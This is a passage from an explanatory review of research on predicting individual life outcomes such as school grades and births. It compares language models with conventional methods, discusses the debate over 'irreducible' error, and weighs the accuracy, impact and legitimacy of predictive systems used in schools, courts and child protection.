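Neither study provides much evidence about the newest methods. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning and did not test language models or tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which developers train in advance to work on many tables of data. Teams in the Dutch competition submitted predictions between April and October 2024. The only language model among the register entries was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The register data had to stay in a secure environment without internet access, so teams could not use models that run only on a company's servers.

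Lundberg and colleagues argue that learning from so many features requires either a vast number of cases or a vast amount of knowledge from outside the data. Language models are worth trying because they have already learned a great deal about jobs, families and illnesses from other text, and might need fewer cases to learn how these affect a particular outcome.

Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *The Book of Life approach*, developed software that turns a person's register entries into a written biography. Text can preserve details of a person's moves, jobs and changing households that are largely lost in a table with one row per person. The team, which again included Salganik, generated over 100 million biographies but kept them to about 1,000 tokens, or three pages, because longer ones needed too much computing power. They acknowledge that the approach has "limited evidence of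 effectiveness".

The competition's language model, which learned from these books, scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the best model, an ensemble of decision trees. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, report that the language model beat a simple demographic benchmark and improved when they added a tree-based model's predictions to the books. The short books therefore lacked some information that the trees could use, or the language model failed to extract it. Longer books and a stronger model might do better, but the competition did not test this.

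Results on other tasks are more encouraging. The language model in *LABOR-LLM* (2024) predicted workers' next occupations better than earlier models did. SODAS's *Processing a life like a language helps predict future personal events* reports that life2vec, a Danish model trained on records of about 6 million people, beat other advanced algorithms by 17% at predicting death. A fine-tuned version of life2vec did not show this advantage at predicting Dutch births, where it also scored 0.57.

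The largest recent gain comes from *LifeSentence* (2026), in which Liu, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a German panel study. They tested it on 13,000 others. When a history was cut off at a random point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. If the conventional models had the same information, the difference in accuracy must be learning error.

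But predicting the next event is very different from predicting grades six years ahead. Many events follow from institutional rules, such as the end of military service following its start. The researchers also assigned retirement at 67 to anyone without an earlier retirement record, which made the timing of some events artificially easy to predict. LifeSentence shows that a language model can learn more from a panel of this size than older methods can, but it doesn't show that such a model would predict Bella's grades any better.

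### Whether "irreducible" is the right word

Better algorithms can reduce only learning error, so estimates of how much they could help depend on what researchers count as irreducible. Yan and Rahal object that error is irreducible only relative to the information available. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which is the randomness that would remain even with the right model and every relevant feature perfectly measured. They argue that nobody can measure aleatoric error, or know how close current predictions are to the best possible accuracy, because nobody knows what data or algorithms people will have in the future. They allow that "life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future".

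Lundberg and colleagues already answer much of this objection by defining error as irreducible only for a given task, since better features would change the task. Their irreducible error therefore includes both aleatoric error and the epistemic error from missing or badly measured features. It is more practical than aleatoric error in Yan and Rahal's sense because researchers can specify the task and, in simple cases, estimate the error. Aleatoric error depends on everything that anyone might ever measure.

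Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "irreducible." Policymakers who have not read the definition may take it to mean permanent, and Yan and Rahal worry that this would discourage efforts to prevent bad outcomes through better prediction. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be the norm with longitudinal surveys, while Yan and Rahal want researchers to discuss predictability only tentatively and in relation to current data and technology. Yan and Rahal also wrote that new kinds of data, often combined with generative AI, were beginning to allow high accuracy, but the Dutch results do not support this for births.

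Yan and Rahal coauthored the Dutch study, and its ceiling partly answers their own claim that such limits are unknowable. Sivak and colleagues derived the ceiling from research on reproduction instead of inferring it from the failure of existing models. They accept that some of what they count as chance may only reflect missing knowledge, but they argue that removing it would require data that will probably never be available, such as records of events inside cells. School grades have no comparable biology to simulate, so it is hard to see how anyone could calculate a similar ceiling for the GPA task.

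## What the findings imply for forecasts about individuals

Lundberg and colleagues have not calculated a ceiling on how accurately school grades can be predicted, so they cannot show that grades will always be hard to predict. They studied only one task and write that they cannot draw firm conclusions about predictability in general. For example, they do not know whether another outcome would be easier to predict from the same features, or whether predicting which children fail would be easier than predicting their exact GPA. They speculate that low predictability is the norm for longitudinal surveys. To test this, they recommend competitions like the Challenge and predictions that researchers register before the outcomes occur.

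Lundberg, Salganik and coauthors make two exceptions, for predictions over very short time horizons and for outcomes that a few features largely determine. They expect both to be rare among the tasks that matter for policy and science. This may be too pessimistic, because household income matters a great deal for policy and was among the most predictable outcomes in the later study of the same cohort.

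### Whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable

Some researchers have asked whether the Challenge shows that life outcomes are unpredictable by nature. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical analysis of what benchmark scores can establish, examines each step needed to reach that conclusion. The low scores would have to hold for new children from the same population, for other datasets and outcomes, and for life outcomes in general. It would also have to be impossible to raise the scores with better models or data.

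The holdout set makes it safe to generalize to new children, but the later steps in the argument are weaker. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Zheng and Cheng, who reached an R² of 0.53 when predicting log hourly wages for people in their forties, and Perdomo and others, who reported high accuracy in predicting school dropout. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that adolescence is volatile and that the cohort's families are poorer than average and face more uncertainty.

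To show that no model or data could predict life outcomes better, researchers would need sufficiently varied methods and enough cases for their best model to come close to the best possible one. They would also have to rule out missing features and a badly defined outcome. The 160 teams used sufficiently varied methods, but 4,242 families are few for 12,942 features, and the interviews revealed facts that the survey had missed or measured badly. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They accept the narrower claim that overall performance "on the data typically available is very likely to be low", particularly for young and marginalised groups.

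They also consider what happens if policymakers draw the wrong conclusion. Policymakers who wrongly believe that outcomes are barely predictable may give up tools that would make their policies more effective and consistent. If they wrongly believe that outcomes are highly predictable, they may expect too much of algorithms, waste public money and harm the people they mean to help. Freiesleben and Zezulka think it reasonable to treat the Challenge as an important caveat, and to expect models to have low average accuracy and do consistently badly for large subgroups. An agency that is too optimistic can find out by testing a system before using it. Excessive pessimism is harder to correct, because an agency that has dismissed prediction has no reason to run the test.

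### How deployed systems differ from the research

Governments already use predictive models in child protection, criminal justice and social services. Cantrell and colleagues compare these systems with their own study of the cohort. The people in the cohort are fairly similar to those the services deal with, because the cohort includes many low-income families and people of colour, who are also over-represented in these services. But the prediction tasks differ in several ways.

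| | Cohort study | Deployed systems | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | About 2,000 families | Often far more | Deployed systems |
| Information on each person | Rich surveys over nine years | Usually administrative records | Cohort study |
| Time horizon | Six years | Often weeks or months | Deployed systems |
| Tailoring | One procedure for 484 outcomes | Can be designed for one outcome | Deployed systems |
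| Drift over time | Training and test data from the same period | Must predict for a later period | Cohort study |

Tailoring a model to each outcome probably matters little, since the Challenge teams could do this and their best scores were close to those of the standard procedure. Adding cases also has limits. In the Dutch competition, millions of register cases did not make up for the lack of the survey's question about intentions.

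The shorter time horizon may be the most important advantage, because it leaves less time for events that could change the outcome. Cantrell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how quickly accuracy falls as the horizon grows. Some well-known systems predict much further ahead than a few months. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the outcomes that eight prominent systems predict. COMPAS, which US courts use in decisions about release and bail, predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, predicts foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years.

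Forecasts over a short horizon can also be inaccurate. The healthcare company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can develop within hours. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues report that the tool's AUC was only 0.63 in an outside evaluation. In that evaluation, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues, including Salganik.

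A model can also fail when conditions change. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", in which a model trained before a reform overestimates the risk that people pose after it. Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its risk thresholds lead to too much detention. Deployed systems may therefore predict better or worse than the published scores for the cohort study, and each system needs its own test on later cases from the place where an agency will use it.

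### Accuracy and impact

Lundberg and colleagues advise decision makers to focus less on accuracy and more on impact, meaning how much decisions based on better predictions improve outcomes. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of a school district's 1,000 pupils will fail a course without help. The district has 100 tutoring places, and tutoring prevents failure for a quarter of the recipients who would otherwise fail.

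| Plan | Tutored pupils who would otherwise fail | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate places at random | 20 | 5 |
| Use a model whose flagged group fails at 40% | 40 | 10 |
| Improve the model so that the rate is 50% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Keep the 40% model and double tutoring's effect | 40 | 20 |

The 40% model is inaccurate by the usual standards. Of the 100 pupils it flags, 60 would have passed anyway, and it misses 160 of the 200 who will fail. If it assigns every flagged pupil a 40% risk and the remaining 900 their average risk of about 18%, its R² is only about 0.03, the same as the median for the hundreds of outcomes in the cohort. Using the model to allocate help still prevents twice as many failures as allocating help at random.

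Improving the tutoring prevents 10 more failures, compared with 2.5 for improving the model. Even if a perfect model gave all 100 places to pupils who would otherwise fail, the tutoring would prevent only 25 failures. Adding places could also help more than improving the model. If the next 100 pupils on the model's list would fail at a rate of 30%, doubling the places would raise the number of prevented failures from 10 to 17.5. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Perdomo found that, when resources are very scarce, adding more typically helps more than targeting the same amount better. However, improving a model may cost a district less than doubling the effect of tutoring.

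The harm from a false alarm also depends on the decision, so the same error rate could be acceptable for tutoring and indefensible for detention. A pupil who did not need tutoring loses a few hours, but a defendant detained unnecessarily may lose months of freedom.

The example assumes that tutoring works equally well for everyone who would otherwise fail. If the flagged pupils have problems that tutoring cannot solve, it might prevent only a tenth of their failures. Tutoring the pupils flagged by the model would then prevent 4 failures. Tutoring pupils chosen at random would still prevent 5 if it worked well enough for the other pupils to keep the overall average at a quarter.

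Liu, Raji and colleagues therefore distinguish targeting by risk from targeting by benefit. Let Y(0) be 1 if a pupil would pass without tutoring and 0 if not, and let Y(1) be the same with tutoring. Risk targeting selects pupils with a low value of E[Y(0)|X], the chance of passing without help given the features X. Benefit targeting selects those with a high value of

E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X]

which is the average improvement among pupils with those features. Benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without tutoring. Researchers need a randomised trial or strong assumptions about how staff chose whom to help in the past. An agency may also prefer to help the people in greatest need even when others would gain more, but Liu, Raji and colleagues want it to make that choice openly.

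### The case for using imperfect predictions

An imperfect prediction may still be better than what it replaces. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and others that replacing judges with a machine learning model in bail decisions could cut the number of people detained before trial by 40% and reduce racial disparities without increasing crime. This is consistent with the low scores in the Challenge, because a bail decision usually concerns a period much shorter than six years, and a model does not have to be accurate to make better decisions than a judge. But this is an estimate of what a model could achieve, and judges may ignore its advice or respond to it selectively.

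Judges and caseworkers who make these decisions without an algorithm must still predict what will happen. If they have only the model's information, they face the same irreducible error. They may know more, for instance from talking to the person, but they may also be inconsistent or biased.

Results from systems in use are mixed. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the predictions together, so the predictions may account for only part of the increase. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested weak or no effects on students, and found that information about schools and districts could target help as well as individual risk scores. In a large trial of a tool that recommended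 programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

### The case against

Even with a perfect prediction of a person's outcome, an official may not know what to do. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, analyse this problem with a mathematical model in which hidden factors determine an outcome and an official can change one factor per person, at a cost. In their simplest case, a good outcome requires two things, which for a college student might be knowing enough calculus and having enough time to study. The official can offer tutoring for the first problem or financial aid for the second.

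Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of 1,000 students lack the calculus and, independently, 20% lack the time. Then 160 students lack only the calculus, 160 lack only the time, 40 lack both, and the other 640 succeed. A perfect prediction identifies all 360 who will fail, but not why. If the official tutors all of them, 160 succeed. A calculus test is a worse predictor because it misses the 160 students who lack only time. But if the official tutors the 200 students it identifies, the same 160 succeed, using 200 tutoring places instead of 360.

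Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version of this for outcomes and factors that are each either good or bad. If an official can make only one yes-or-no measurement, some other measurement is more useful than a perfect prediction of the outcome, unless a single action would produce a good outcome for everybody. The result assumes that the official already knows how the factors produce the outcome, which is rarely true of school grades. Prediction can also be worth having even when it is not the best guide. Jon Kleinberg coauthored both this paper and the bail estimate, and the two are consistent because prediction can help with some decisions and be a poor basis for others.

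Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight in detail. They argue that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them, whereas until now civil society groups have had to prove harm.

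Limited accuracy is only one of their seven objections, and several of the others would apply even to an accurate model. A system may predict the wrong thing, as when a health programme uses patients' future costs as a measure of their medical needs. People may change their behaviour to influence their scores, or have no effective way to challenge a decision. A decision based on a prediction may also change the outcome, as when setting a higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

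Wang and colleagues also dispute an earlier argument by Kleinberg and others that many policy problems require only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case where the best intervention could be identified without studying cause and effect. The tutoring example partly supports them, because the model's value depended on how much tutoring helped the pupils it flagged. But an agency can improve on its current practice without finding the best possible intervention. A trial that compares decisions made with and without the model can show whether it helps, even if nobody fully understands why.

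The poor results in the Challenge strengthen the case for requiring developers to show that their systems are accurate, since a large dataset and a complex model do not guarantee accuracy. The results do not justify rejecting every system, and it would be inconsistent to require evidence of an algorithm's accuracy but not of the accuracy of the rule or official it would replace.

Salganik's public statements are closer to this conditional view than to a general rejection. In Princeton University's *Projecting the Outcomes of People's Lives with AI Isn't So Simple* (2020), he said the Challenge results "show us that machine learning isn't magic". In his interview with Maffeo and Rudin, he said policymakers in criminal justice and child protection would need careful empirical work to learn whether a model performs well in their setting, and careful thought about whether prediction is the best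 way to achieve their aims.

He also warned about the drawbacks of complexity. The winning GPA model was "basically impossible to understand", and his team often could not reproduce other participants' published results even with their code and data. He suggested that governments could use their purchasing power to get better systems, for example by buying only those that have passed a fairness audit or a test like the Challenge.

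### Averages and individuals

Researchers can learn about groups even when they can't predict individual outcomes well. The uncertainty in a group's estimated average, called its standard error, is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of outcomes within the group and n is the number of people sampled. If two samples of 400 children, each from a different group, had average GPAs of 2.7 and 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in each, the standard error of each average would be 0.6/20, or 0.03. The difference of 0.3 would then be very unlikely to be due to chance.

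Yet the difference is little help in predicting any one child's grades. If grades in both groups follow a bell curve, a random child from the higher group has better grades than a random child from the lower group only about 64% of the time. Group membership accounts for about 6% of the variance in grades. Sampling 40,000 children from each group would reduce the standard error to 0.003, but the typical child would still be about 0.6 points from the group average. This is one way hundreds of articles could be right about the cohort's patterns even though nobody could predict how a particular child would do.

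Lundberg and colleagues propose that social scientists, who have mostly studied differences between group averages, should also study variation within groups and its causes. Two groups of children might both have an average GPA of 3.0, but in the first nearly everyone is close to 3.0, while in the second half the children have a 2.0 and half have a 4.0. The averages are the same, but a forecast for an individual would be far less accurate in the second group. When the children in a group all have the same observed characteristics, the variance within that group is what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error.

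Research on why life outcomes are hard to predict could be useful even if it never improves a forecast. Suppose grades vary more among poorer children because their families have less money to cope with a death or a lost job. A policy that helped families soon after such events could reduce the variation, and nobody would have to predict which families would need it.
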